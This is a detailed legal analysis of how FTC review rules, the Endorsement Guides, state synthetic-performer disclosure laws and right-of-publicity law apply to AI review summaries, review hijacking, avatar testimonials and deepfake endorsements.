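| Shows all reviews, but tells the model to ignore criticism | Probably not | Likely, if the missing criticism matters to buyers |
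| Hides low-rated reviews and summarises the rest | Likely, if the page implies that it shows most or all reviews | Likely |
| Shows a summary but no reviews | Doubtful, because there are no displayed reviews to misdescribe | Depends on whether the summary is fair |

The retailer in the second row could make the strongest defense, which is that anyone can scroll down and read the complaints. According to FTC staff guidance on the order of reviews, putting all the five-star reviews first does not violate the suppression provision, but it may violate Section 5 if it makes negative reviews hard to find or know about. A summary that omits every complaint could have a similar effect, because shoppers who have read it have less reason to scroll down.

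The Endorsement Guides support this reading. Their warning about edits that distort customers' views also covers organising or boosting reviews. An instruction to summarise only the praise would be strong evidence of distortion. Without one, the FTC would have to compare the summary with many reviews and explain why the missing complaint mattered.

A neutral rule can also produce a misleading summary. A retailer might set its model to cover only the product and ignore comments about delivery and returns. FTC staff allow a business to exclude reviews that discuss only customer service if it treats positive and negative ones equally, but they warn that suppressing reviews about a seller's service, delivery or returns can still be deceptive under Section 5. If the summary is headed "Customers say" rather than something narrower, such as "What customers say about comfort", readers could assume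 that nobody had trouble getting a refund.

Section 465.7(b) is also limited to reviews of products or services that the business sells. It could cover a restaurant that summarises its own reviews, but it would not cover a search engine that summarises reviews of the restaurant, because the search engine does not sell the meals. It is less clear how the provision applies to a marketplace that displays and delivers goods for other merchants.

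### From "customers say" to "I"

A seller can give a model the same four pillow reviews and ask for the merged testimonial, in which one person praises the pillow's shape, its coolness and its effect on her neck, and mentions a pleased husband. Or it can ask for a summary in the third person:

> Customers say the pillow keeps its shape and stays cool, and some report less neck stiffness. One mentions a chemical smell in the first few days.

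The third-person version is the seller's account of what several people wrote. If it has a label such as Amazon's, readers know roughly where it came from and may be able to check it against the reviews. It could still be wrong, for example if "some" meant only Denise, but it doesn't present a made-up person as a reviewer.

The first-person version is a composite testimonial from a speaker who does not exist. If the seller uses the text in an ad, it is disseminating a testimonial, so § 465.2(b) applies and the hosting exemption does not. The seller also knows that the text combines several people's comments, because it asked the model to combine them. If it publishes the text among its customer reviews, it has probably created a false review under § 465.2(a). Section 230 would offer little protection in either case, because the seller has written its own promotional message.

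The seller's best defence is that every detail is true of someone. The 2024 rule prohibits only material misrepresentations, and a buyer who wants a cool pillow may not care whether the person who called it cool also has a husband. The seller could also have printed the same information as four short quotations without breaking any rule.

However, four separate quotations don't imply that the benefits occur together. Suppose 60% of the pillow's buyers have less neck stiffness, 50% find it stays cool and 40% find it keeps its shape. If these results are unrelated, only 12% of buyers will get all three. The combination may be rarer still if the customers bought different versions, such as a thin pillow that stays cool and a thick one that supports the neck. A buyer could reasonably choose the pillow because one person seemed to have gotten every benefit. Under the Endorsement Guides, the ad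 would also imply that buyers generally get this combination.

The composite also makes the customers sound more satisfied than they were. Denise was only mildly pleased, and the customer who praised the pillow's coolness may have disliked everything else about it. When the model joins their best sentences, it drops these reservations, and the invented speaker sounds enthusiastic. A third-person summary can also omit reservations, but it can report that customers disagreed, which a single satisfied speaker cannot do.

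A prominent note such as "Combined from four customers' comments" would help by correcting the false impression that one person is speaking. A note in small print might not, because the repeated "I" and "my" would contradict it. With either note, the composite would still imply that a customer can get all the benefits together.

Changing a few words could make a spoken summary sound like a testimonial. A synthetic voice that says "customers like how cool it stays" is reporting reviews. If the voice says "I love how cool it stays", some listeners may take it for a customer, particularly if the ad presents it as a friend giving advice.

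## Showing one product's reviews on another

A review can mislead buyers even when a real customer wrote every word of it. Suppose the pillow seller replaces its foam pillow with a latex one and leaves Denise's comment on the page. Her words "this pillow" now refer to one she has never slept on, so readers will wrongly believe that the latex pillow helped her neck. This is review reuse, which the FTC and many lawyers call review hijacking. Comparing the published comment with the original would not reveal the problem, because the words are identical.

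### How reviews move between products

Sellers most often show one product's reviews on another through a feature that marketplaces provide for good reasons. Amazon lets sellers group versions of a product, such as a shirt in six colours, as "variations" on one page so that buyers don't have to browse separate listings. The page shows the total number of ratings, the average star rating and the reviews for the whole group. If one version has earned a "#1 Best Seller" or "Amazon's Choice" badge, the others display it too. Reviews of the red shirt are still useful to someone buying the blue one, but grouping becomes a problem when the products differ in ways a buyer would care about.

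Reviews can also end up on the wrong product without anyone moving them, as when a manufacturer changes a product's formula but keeps the old listing. Bazaarvoice, which sells review software, tells clients not to carry reviews over to a newer model with "a substantially different formula or makeup", especially if the change could affect someone's health.

According to FTC staff, a business that passes its customers' reviews to a third-party platform isn't liable under the 2024 rule if some turn out to be false, unless it bought them or procured them from insiders. That guidance covers false reviews, but a genuine review can also end up on the wrong product, because the receiving site has to match each review to an item in its own catalogue.

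### The Bountiful case

The FTC brought its first case over review hijacking in February 2023, against The Bountiful Company, which makes Nature's Bounty and Sundown supplements. The FTC alleged that during 2020 and 2021, Bountiful asked Amazon to create many variation groups that combined supplements with different formulations.

In March 2020, Bountiful launched two kinds of stress-relief gummies and had Amazon group them with three established products, which were capsules and tablets with different ingredients. Buyers had given the gummies only 3.2 stars, but after Amazon grouped the products, the gummies' page showed the group's average of 4.5, according to Natural Products Insider's *FTC approves $600,000 fine for Bountiful in ‘review hijacking’ case*.

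A pooled average can hide a product's low ratings if the product has few of them. Suppose the established products had 9,000 ratings averaging 4.5 and the gummies had 100 averaging 3.2. The combined average would be 4.49, which would be displayed as 4.5. The gummies' displayed rating would rise by 1.3 stars, with almost no effect on the older products' rating.

One Bountiful employee explained in an email that the new products "were NOT selling" and that grouping let them "borrow" the badges. According to another email, people did not love the gummies, but sales "spiked the second we variated the pages and they continue to grow". This is unusually direct evidence that borrowed ratings affect what people buy, although the extra traffic on a popular page may also have contributed to the spike.

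According to the FTC's *The Bountiful Company; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023), the agency alleged that Bountiful had falsely represented that the apparent reviewers of some of its products had used and endorsed them. It also alleged that the company had misrepresented those products' number of ratings, average ratings, best-seller status and Amazon's Choice badges. The FTC did not allege that anyone had written a fake review.

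Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000, and in March 2024 the FTC announced that it was sending more than $527,000 of this to consumers. The 20-year order forbids the company to misrepresent what customers think by linking different products or by "organizing", "selectively publishing" or "editing" reviews, so it would cover a misleading AI rewrite as well as linking products again.

The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said it had used variations to highlight similar products and had not deceived shoppers, according to Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company ‘Hijacked’ Amazon reviews to boost sales*. The law firm BakerHostetler's *Review Hijacking Abusing Third Party Marketplaces* complains that the FTC sued before issuing any guidance, and compares the practice to an ordinary line extension, in which a new product's label mentions that it comes from the leading brand.

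The comparison doesn't help Bountiful much. A label that mentions the leading brand indicates that the brand is popular, whereas the merged page showed buyers a 4.5-star rating for these gummies. The complaint about guidance is stronger for sellers whose products are nearly the same. Marc Ullman, a lawyer who called Bountiful's conduct "incredibly deceptive", told Natural Products Insider that Amazon had made his clients start again with no reviews after minor formula changes.

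### The provision the FTC dropped

Five months after suing Bountiful, the FTC proposed a rule to ban the practice. Section 465.3 would have barred a business from using a review written for one product so that it appeared to be about a "substantially different product", or from causing someone else to do so. The FTC defined this as a product that differs from the other in "one or more material attributes other than color, size, count, or flavor".

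Trade associations and retailers responded with products that failed the definition but could, they argued, share reviews harmlessly. The FTC's *Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a notice about the hearing on the proposal, lists many of them:

- The Interactive Advertising Bureau named a book sold as a paperback, hardback, e-book and audiobook.
- Amazon named undershirts with crew necks and V-necks.
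- The US Chamber of Commerce named cotton and sateen sheets, and a ceramic bowl with or without handles.
- The Association of National Advertisers named sunscreens with different protection factors.

Only some reviews of one version of a product apply to another. An opinion of a novel's plot is as useful to someone buying the audiobook as to someone buying the paperback, but a review of a factor 50 sunscreen that says "I didn't burn" could mislead someone buying factor 15.

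The book example shows a weakness in the definition. An attribute is material if buyers care about it when they choose, and people who want an audiobook certainly care about the format. But a difference can matter to buyers and still leave most of the reviews accurate. The exempt attributes have the opposite problem. The definition would have let vanilla and mango protein powders share reviews, even though buyers can't learn from praise for the vanilla whether the mango tastes good. Some commenters suggested taking flavour off the exempt list, while others wanted to add attributes or scrap the list.

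The Interactive Advertising Bureau asked the FTC to treat as a disputed question of fact whether colour, size, count and flavour were the only differences that would not confuse shoppers. Had the FTC agreed, it would have had to allow evidence and cross-examination on the point. Instead, it announced in January 2024 that it would not proceed with § 465.3 "at this time", so it no longer needed to decide the question. When it issued the final rule that August, the FTC said it could not resolve the concerns about the definition on the evidence it had. It reserved the section number and said it would address the comments if it returned to the subject.

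The FTC still considered the practice deceptive. It had also concluded that the practice was prevalent, although it based this on one earlier case and several news articles.

### What Section 5 still forbids

The FTC brought the Bountiful case under Sections 5 and 12 of the FTC Act. Section 12 covers false advertising of products such as food and drugs. Both sections remain in force, so a seller who merges the listings of two different supplements today risks the same charges. Without the proposed rule, however, the FTC lacks the faster route to refunds and civil penalties that a rule provides.

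The ban in § 465.2 on misrepresenting whether a speaker used the product may still apply to some reused reviews. Its wording would cover the pillow seller if it quoted Denise's comment about the foam pillow in an ad for the latex one. The seller would be disseminating a testimonial from someone who never used the latex pillow, and its record of her order would show which one she bought. The ban fits merged listings less well, because the relevant paragraphs apply to businesses that create, sell or buy false reviews, and a seller who groups two products has done none of these. A seller could also argue that the FTC would not have drafted § 465.3 if § 465.2 already covered merged listings.

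The FTC has not tested either argument. By October 2025 it had brought no further review hijacking cases, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Revives “Review Hijacking” Concept Dropped from FTC Rulemaking*. Its 2026 order against TruHeight, which sold growth supplements for children and teenagers, concerns fake and incentivised reviews. But the order bars the company from misrepresenting that a reviewer used a product, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update August 2026* (2026). That wording would apply if TruHeight moved genuine reviews to a product the reviewers had never tried.

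### Niagen's challenge to Reus

The definition the FTC abandoned reappeared in industry self-regulation. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, decides disputes between competitors and issues recommendations that companies usually follow but that it cannot enforce. In October 2025 it ruled on a challenge by Niagen Bioscience to a rival supplement maker, Reus Research.

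Reus's supplement Cata-Kor NAD+ Advanced was only a few months old but already had thousands of ratings and reviews on Amazon and TikTok. (NAD+ is a molecule found in the body, unrelated to the NAD that decided the case.) NAD found that many of them predated the launch or belonged to an earlier Reus product, which had a different active ingredient, nicotinamide riboside.

NAD concluded that the two were "substantially different products" and that Reus should not combine their ratings and reviews, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Reus Cata-Kor NAD+ Claims Supported* (2025). NAD recommended that Reus take steps to have the old reviews removed, and Reus agreed.

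The decision also suggests why the old reviews mattered. NAD found no evidence for the health claims Reus made about the NAD+ in its products. Reus had submitted no human studies of oral NAD+ and had not tested its own products for these effects. A buyer who saw thousands of ratings might reasonably have assumed that the supplement had at least satisfied the people who took it, but many of those reviewers had taken a different product.

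Kelley Drye says this appears to be NAD's first decision on review hijacking and notes that it leaves many questions open, such as whether a new dosage or a switch from capsules to gummies makes a product substantially different. The product in this case had a new active ingredient, which would make it substantially different under almost any test.

Procter & Gamble had raised a related problem earlier in 2025, when it challenged a claim by the diaper brand Rascals. According to *NAD Decision Addresses Review Claims* (2025), the claim was based on reviews of diapers, training pants and wipes from websites around the world, and Procter & Gamble objected that the diapers sold abroad might differ from the American ones. Rascals added a disclosure of what it had counted, but NAD considered the disclosure too inconspicuous.

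Niagen and Reus were still in dispute in 2026, but over health claims rather than reviews. In a case Reus had started, NAD's appeal board recommended in May that Niagen drop or modify several such claims for its own supplements, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026).

### Amazon draws its own line

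In January 2026, Amazon acknowledged in *Changes to review sharing across product variations starting Feb 12* that all of a product's variations shared their reviews, including variations whose features or specifications differed significantly. Between February and the end of May, it planned to limit sharing to variations with minor differences that don't affect how the product works.

The new policy differs from the FTC's proposal in several places. The Amazon column combines its announcement with details from PPC Land's *Amazon's Seller Assistant now checks review sharing eligibility per variation* (2026):

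| How the products differ | FTC's proposed § 465.3 | Amazon's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or pack size | Could share reviews | Share reviews |
| Size | Could share reviews | Share only if the function is the same: king and queen bedding do, two-waffle and four-waffle makers don't |
| Flavour | Could share reviews | Don't share reviews |
| Scent | Could not share if the scent was material | Cleaning sprays share reviews, perfumes and candles don't |
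| Ingredients or fabric | Could not share if the difference was material | Don't share reviews |

Amazon's approach to scent is better than a fixed list of attributes because it takes into account what the product is for, but it is harder to apply consistently. One seller pointed out on Amazon's forum that the guidelines listed flavour as a difference that allows products to share reviews, but also used chocolate and vanilla protein powder as an example of products that could not. Another seller welcomed the change as a dog owner, because he couldn't tell which of ten flavours of dog food dogs liked when they all had identical ratings.

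The effect on a listing can be large. PPC Land gives the example of a supplement whose five flavours have 3,000 reviews between them. A new mango version with 40 reviews of its own would previously have appeared in search results with all 3,000, and now appears with 40.

However, Amazon decides which versions qualify from a label the seller attaches to the listing, not from the products themselves. Products labelled as differing in "flavor" lose their shared reviews, but would keep them if the seller labelled the difference as "pattern". Amazon says it will stop sharing reviews across the whole group if it finds a seller has used labels inconsistently. It has also given sellers an AI assistant that identifies eligible versions, but the assistant relies on the same label, so it would repeat a seller's mistake.

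### When software carries the reviews over

People at Bountiful decided to merge the listings and explained why in emails. An AI system could create the same false impression without anyone deciding to. This is an inference from how shared reviews and AI summaries work, not a documented case.

Suppose the seller's thin and thick pillows share a page. Buyers say the thin one stays cool and the thick one supports the neck. A model that receives all the reviews together might write, "Customers say it stays cool and supports the neck." Each half is accurate, but customers didn't say both things about either pillow. The error can also hurt the seller. If Denise's complaint about a chemical smell is about the foam pillow, a summary on a page shared with the latex one could put buyers off the latex pillow, which doesn't smell.

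A careful shopper reading individual reviews has some chance of noticing that a review is for a different version, because the site may show which version the customer bought or the customer may mention it. A summary usually omits these details. Amazon's new policy should reduce the problem if its summaries group reviews the same way as its star ratings, but a wrongly labelled listing would still mix reviews of different versions.

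A seller's own marketing software could make a similar mistake. A tool that searches old reviews for praise about neck pain might quote Denise's sentence word for word in the latex pillow's ad. The seller could still be liable under Section 5, whatever it intended. Bountiful's emails made the company look bad, but the charge of misrepresenting its ratings would have been the same without them. Under Section 465.2, however, the FTC would have to show that the seller knew or should have known that Denise had never used the latex pillow.

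A seller could use software to reject any review that is older than the product or belongs to a different order code. This may not be difficult, since NAD could identify some of Reus's old reviews from their dates alone. For summaries, the site could give the model only the reviews of the version on display. A heading such as "What customers say about all our pillows" would also be accurate, but it would be of little use to a shopper who wants to know about the latex pillow.

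## Avatars and copied people who deliver testimonials

A seller can quote a customer accurately, about the right product, and still mislead buyers about who is speaking. For example, an AI-generated woman might read Denise's comment about her pillow to the camera and say "my neck", as if she were the customer. The seller could also use AI to copy Denise, so that she appears to say on video what she only typed or never said at all. Either ad may deceive buyers, and copying a real person may also violate her right to control how advertisers use her identity.

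### From script to speaker

Tools such as TikTok's Symphony give advertisers ready-made avatars. The advertiser picks an avatar and supplies a script, and the software converts the script into speech and animates the avatar's face and lips to match. The result can look like a video a customer filmed at home. If the script says "I", viewers will assume that the speaker is describing his or her own life.

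Brands have begun using artificial people to promote products on social media, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). In July 2026, The New York Times reported finding hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers praising supplements to American consumers, according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026).

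In their guidance on the 2024 rule, FTC staff answer a question about stock avatars that names Symphony. They say the rule does not ban all use of avatars in marketing. A stock avatar does not give a "consumer review" as the rule defines one, but it might give a testimonial. In that case, the rule prohibits the ad only if the "underlying" testimonial is fake or false.

The word "underlying" points to the source of the script. If the avatar reads the grammar-corrected version of Denise's comment, the underlying testimonial is hers and is true. If it reads the intensified version, the testimonial misrepresents her experience, whoever delivers it. If a copywriter made up the whole story, an ad that passes the avatar off as a customer can violate § 465.2.

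An avatar with a true script can still be deceptive under Section 5. Staff cite two provisions of the Endorsement Guides:

- **§ 255.1(g)** concerns endorsements that appear with the image of someone other than the endorser. The ad is deceptive if the image misrepresents a material attribute of the person who gave the endorsement.
- **§ 255.2(c)**, which also covers dubbed footage, concerns ads that present their speakers as "actual consumers", directly or by implication. An ad that uses anyone else should clearly say so.

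An avatar that looks much younger than Denise is a problem under § 255.1(g) if buyers would care about her age, as some would for a pillow that eases stiff necks. The avatar's age makes no difference under § 255.2(c), which requires a disclosure if the ad implies that the avatar is the customer.

### Avatars and actors

Staff give almost the same answer about actors who play real customers. The rule does not cover the practice unless the underlying testimonials are fake or false, but using actors this way may be deceptive under the same two provisions. Actors in an "obviously fictional dramatization" are not giving testimonials. The same should be true of an avatar in one.

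In practice, avatars are more likely to mislead than actors. Viewers of a polished television commercial half expect the people in it to be actors, but avatar videos can imitate the phone videos that real customers post, which have none of the usual signs of a performance. Unlike an avatar, an actor can also try the product at home for a week. And a seller who wants fifty apparent customers has to hire fifty actors, but needs only fifty scripts with an avatar tool.

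An avatar in a white coat gives a health product the apparent authority of a doctor as well as a customer. A California bill, SB 1146, would have required disclosures in ads that used AI-generated people to sell supplements or medical goods and services. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Senator Lena Gonzalez, written notices would have had to be prominent and easy to read, and audio ads would have had to open with a spoken notice. The bill passed the state Senate but stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

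### Can an avatar have an experience?

That same month, a vice president of NAD, the industry's self-regulatory body, told MediaPost that no avatar can have "used a product and experienced its benefits".

Taken literally, this would rule out any avatar that speaks as a satisfied user. That is plainly right when the story is made up, because no one slept on the pillow. The objection is weaker when the avatar reads Denise's words, because she did use the pillow. An actor who has never used the product is in the same position as the avatar, and the FTC allows actors to deliver real testimonials.

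Whether an avatar misleads viewers depends largely on how the script introduces the testimonial. If the avatar says, "Denise, one of our customers, wrote that her neck is a bit less stiff", it is reporting someone else's experience. If it says "my neck" with no explanation, viewers will believe that the woman on screen slept on the pillow, which is false. The seller could reply that the error is harmless because buyers still get an accurate account of a real customer's experience.

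That reply is fairly good for a pillow but poor for a face cream, because viewers look at a customer's skin when she praises a cream on video. If an avatar with flawless skin reads a real customer's praise, the script may be accurate, but the picture shows a result nobody had. The same goes for clothes, make-up, hair dye and weight-loss products, where the speaker's body is part of the evidence.

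NAD does not appear to have decided a case about an avatar testimonial. Its AI work has focused on how companies describe the performance and features of AI products, according to National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026). The vice president's statement is therefore a hint of how NAD might rule, and a competitor bringing the first challenge would probably quote it. NAD would still have to decide whether it matters that an avatar's words came from a real customer.

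### New York's disclosure law

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose that an ad contains a "synthetic performer", whether or not the ad misleads anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, the first of its kind in the United States, on 11 December 2025.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance, and that performer must be "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

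The avatar in the sunny bedroom easily fits this definition, but photographs are harder to classify. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide to the statute, lists AI-generated models in product photos as likely to count. If the seller prints Denise's written comment beside an AI-generated portrait, however, it isn't obvious that a still image counts as a "performance". The portrait could breach the Endorsement Guides either way if it misrepresents something about her that matters to buyers.

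The duty falls on anyone in the business of dealing in a product or service who produces or creates an ad for it, but only if that person has "actual knowledge" that the ad contains a synthetic performer. A seller who types the script into an avatar tool knows this, but one who receives a finished video from an agency may not. The bill as introduced also counted what the seller's agents and employees knew, but legislators removed those words. Croke Fairchild points out that careful records of how a company made its ads could give it the knowledge that triggers the duty. It recommends keeping them anyway, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

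The law has several exceptions:

- Audio ads are exempt, so a synthetic customer can speak on the radio without a label.
- Ads for films, games and other expressive works are exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the work does.
- Ads that use AI "solely" to translate a human performer's language are exempt.
- Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media are exempt when they only carry someone else's ad.

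Under the translation exception, a seller who dubs a video of Denise into German needs no New York label. Croke Fairchild doubts that the exception applies if the software also reshapes her lips to fit the German words, because that alters the picture as well. But the video may fall outside the definition anyway, because Denise would still be recognisable. Separately, the Endorsement Guides probably call for disclosure when a voice is synthetic.

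The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law has no rule for counting violations. If the pillow seller runs fifty different avatar videos without a label, it owes $246,000 if each video counts separately, or $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one violation. The $5,000 penalty is less than a tenth of the maximum for one violation of the FTC's 2024 rule.

Lawyers also disagree about the law's geographic reach. The law firm Lowenstein says in a client note (2026) that the law applies to any ad distributed to New York audiences, wherever the advertiser is. Croke Fairchild considers this an open question because the older part of the same section refers to ads placed before the public "in this state" and the new part does not. It still advises national advertisers to assume that the law covers them. Croke Fairchild also thinks the duty rests mainly on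 the brand rather than its advertising agency.

The statute does not specify who enforces it. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit and cited the law among those her office can use, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). No penalties are known to have been imposed under it so far. At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no official guidance on the law and no major lawsuit against it.

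The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the New York law's biggest supporter, according to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). The American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed the law for "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process". That criticism was largely right, because the law requires a "conspicuous" disclosure but doesn't define the word or suggest any text. The law could also be challenged under the First Amendment and by the federal government. Hours after Hochul signed it, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though lawyers disagree about whether the order covers this one.

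### California's version

California's governor signed a similar law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. Its drafters answered some of the complaints about New York's. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), from a service that tracks legislation, defines a clear disclosure and supplies model wording:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 9 June 2026 | Probably 1 January 2027, the usual date for new laws |
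| Performers covered | Any synthetic performer, possibly including people in the background | Only "prominent" ones, who demonstrate the product, deliver the message, or illustrate or react to it |
| Audio ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Technology | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI |
| Knowledge | The advertiser must actually know | No such condition in the text |
| Label | No set wording | Similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" |
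| Consequence | $1,000, then $5,000 | A violation of the state's false advertising law |
| Media that carry the ad | Exempt | Must remove it once they receive a court order against it |

An avatar that delivers a testimonial is prominent by definition, because it voices the commercial message. California's rule also covers voices, which New York's does not, so a synthetic "customer" in a podcast ad would need a label in California.

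The California legislature also wrote that the label is "a purely factual commercial disclosure". This wording is meant for the courts, which give states more room to require factual statements in advertising than to compel other speech. The advertising industry had argued the bill "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). But a one-line notice is a light burden for an advertiser who chose to use an avatar, and the law does not restrict what the avatar may say.

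SAG-AFTRA sponsored this bill too. *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) presents it as a protection for consumers and for people whose jobs avatars might take. These two aims call for different labels. A label saying that no human performed is enough to protect actors, but a buyer who hears a testimonial also needs to know whether any customer had the experience described.

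Neither state requires the advertiser to say that. If an avatar says "My neck pain is gone!" above the words "This performance features a synthetic performer", viewers learn that the avatar is artificial, but they may well assume that it is reading a customer's words, as an actor would. The ad is still deceptive if no customer wrote them, even though the label is accurate.

Croke Fairchild goes further, telling clients that a label cannot make an AI-generated "customer" lawful because "the endorsement itself is the violation". The advice is sound for most ads, but it slightly overstates the FTC's rule, which covers only material misrepresentations. A label such as "This character is made up, and no customer said this" would remove the false belief, but few sellers would want to run it because it would also remove the reason for using a testimonial. Even with that label, the seller would need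 evidence that the pillow relieves neck pain.

If the avatar is reading Denise's comment, the seller can use the label "AI-generated performer reading the words of Denise, a customer." In California, it would be safer to keep the statutory phrase as well.

### The suit against EBY

A digital replica is an AI-made imitation of an identifiable person's face, body or voice. It can be more persuasive than an avatar because viewers may already know and trust the person.

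In June 2026, a lifestyle content creator sued EBY, an underwear company that promotes body inclusivity. According to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*, she had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the company. She alleges that EBY used AI to create a "deepfake" of her and posted a video showing it partially nude. The allegations are unproven.

She had agreed to promote the brand, so the dispute will probably depend on how far her permission went. An ambassador might reasonably expect a company to repost her photographs, crop them or add its logo. An ordinary ambassador agreement is much harder to read as permission to invent a performance, especially one involving nudity. A contract could allow replicas, but the company would want to point to a clause that expressly allowed them.

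The case also matters to buyers, because a video of an ambassador in a company's underwear suggests that she put it on and was happy to appear in it. If she never wore the item shown, the video could misrepresent her experience under § 465.2. If she did wear it, her experience may be real, but the video still shows her doing something she never did. Many buyers watch such a video mainly to learn how a garment fits, which generated footage of a generated body cannot show.

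In another suit, which does not involve AI, a model accuses Victoria's Secret of using her entire face in an Instagram perfume ad when the contract allowed less than 30% of it, according to Law360's *Victoria's Secret Violated Deal For Instagram Ad, Model Says*. Permission can be this narrow, and a company with generative tools can exceed it without another photo shoot, because a few approved pictures may be enough to produce new ones.

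### The right of publicity

The claim that best fits such cases is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of her identity. It comes mainly from state law, so protection varies by state. In April 2025, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness.

California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), is among the most detailed. Anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise something without prior consent is liable. The injured person can claim at least $750, plus the profits from the use. To establish those profits, she has to prove only the gross revenue from the use, and the advertiser must then prove its expenses. A court may also award punitive damages. If it orders the advertiser to withdraw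 the ad, the advertiser normally has two business days to comply.

The winner also recovers its legal fees from the loser. This helps someone like Denise, whose claim might be too small to interest a lawyer, but she would have to pay the seller's fees if she lost.

SB 1111, signed on 30 September 2026, states that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica. The definition covers highly realistic imitations of people who never performed. It also covers real performances if someone has "materially altered" their "fundamental character". It would therefore cover a genuine video that a seller edited to make the person say something quite different, but not one that only had its colour corrected.

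Supporters and commentators disagree about how much SB 1111 changed the law. The bill's author argued that the lack of a comprehensive legal framework left victims of AI deepfakes "with no remedy", according to the California Assembly's analysis. *A quick look at California’s recent Right of Publicity amendment* (2025), a comment on an earlier amendment, argues that the word "likeness" was always meant as a catch-all and already covered replicas. For advertising, the second argument is stronger. According to its official digest, SB 1111 would "clarify" the law, and a realistic copy of someone's face is a likeness in any ordinary sense. The bill's amendment is still useful because defendants can no longer argue that "likeness" excludes replicas.

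The same amendment removed a presumption that protected employers. If an employee's picture was incidental to an ad, the law used to presume that the employer had not knowingly used it without consent. Sellers often use staff as models, and a company that makes a replica from staff photographs can no longer rely on that presumption.

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law protect living people. On the day Hochul signed the disclosure law, she signed a companion bill expanding the rights that continue after death, according to Lowenstein. The disclosure law leaves these rights intact, so a label does not replace consent. Tennessee has also amended its right of publicity in response to AI.

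### When the person is hard to recognise

The right of publicity protects people whom viewers can identify. If an advertiser alters a real person's picture until viewers can no longer identify them, the ad can instead fall under New York's disclosure law, which covers unidentifiable performers.

Caldwell (2026), in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company*, reports that a Nigerian-Australian model has sued a suit company he used to work for, alleging that it used AI to "whitewash" him for later ads. If people who know a model can still recognise him, an altered picture uses his likeness. If nobody can, a publicity claim becomes harder, but the figure may count as a synthetic performer. New York's definition expressly includes "modified" assets. However, the model would get nothing from a disclosure penalty, because the statute gives him no express right to sue.

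Under California's law, a person in a photograph is identifiable if a viewer can reasonably determine that she is the person complaining. She doesn't have to be famous, so Denise would meet that test even if no buyer had heard of her. New York's disclosure law is less clear about customers. It refers to an "identifiable natural performer" without explaining who must be able to identify her, and almost no one who saw a replica of Denise would recognize her.

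### Copied creators and celebrities

Emily Schuman, who writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere, had no agreement with the brands that her copied image promoted. Arielle Pardes of The Guardian reported on at least three such fabrications in September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026). In a sponsored Instagram ad based on an old selfie, Schuman appeared to hold up a vial of weight-loss medication for the telehealth company Gala. In another ad, a version of her with darker hair applied foundation for a cosmetics brand. TikTok posts appeared to show her promoting a blood-testing company.

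Schuman learned of the medication ad from followers who wrote to ask about the sponsorship. They found it out of character, but many evidently thought it might be real. Their reaction is good evidence that a replica can convey an endorsement even to people who know the person's work well. The ad came down only after weeks of complaints to Meta.

For well-known people, the same technique threatens their business as well as their reputation. LeBron James sued the makers of an AI sports-betting app in November 2026, alleging that they used AI-generated images of him in their marketing without permission, according to gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026).

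FTC staff say that making a celebrity's avatar praise a product without permission violates the 2024 rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had given a testimonial. A picture alone may not give that impression. Staff also say that a celebrity who only signs autographs at a shop's opening probably communicates nothing about having used its products. An unauthorised picture of an athlete beside a betting app's logo could therefore infringe his right of publicity without being a false testimonial. The FTC would have a stronger case if the picture showed him placing a bet on the app.

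### A replica of a willing customer

Most small sellers have no reason to copy an athlete. They are more likely to ask a customer like Denise for a selfie and a short voice recording, then use AI to turn her written comment into a video. If she agrees, the video avoids most of the problems with avatars because she is a real person who owns the pillow and wrote the words.

Yet Denise never spoke these words. If a synthetic version of her beams while saying "a bit less stiff", she may sound delighted when she was only mildly pleased. A change of tone can distort a customer's opinion as much as the rewording that § 255.1(b) of the Endorsement Guides warns against. Sending her the finished video gives her a chance to object, which a general consent form signed in advance does not.

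The law treats the possible versions of this video quite differently, assuming that the ad names Denise where it uses her words and presents the speaker as a customer:

| Video | False testimonial under § 465.2? | Disclosure under § 255.2(c)? | New York label? | Denise's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor reads Denise's comment | No | Yes | No | Needed for her name |
| Avatar reads Denise's comment | No | Yes | Yes | Needed for her name |
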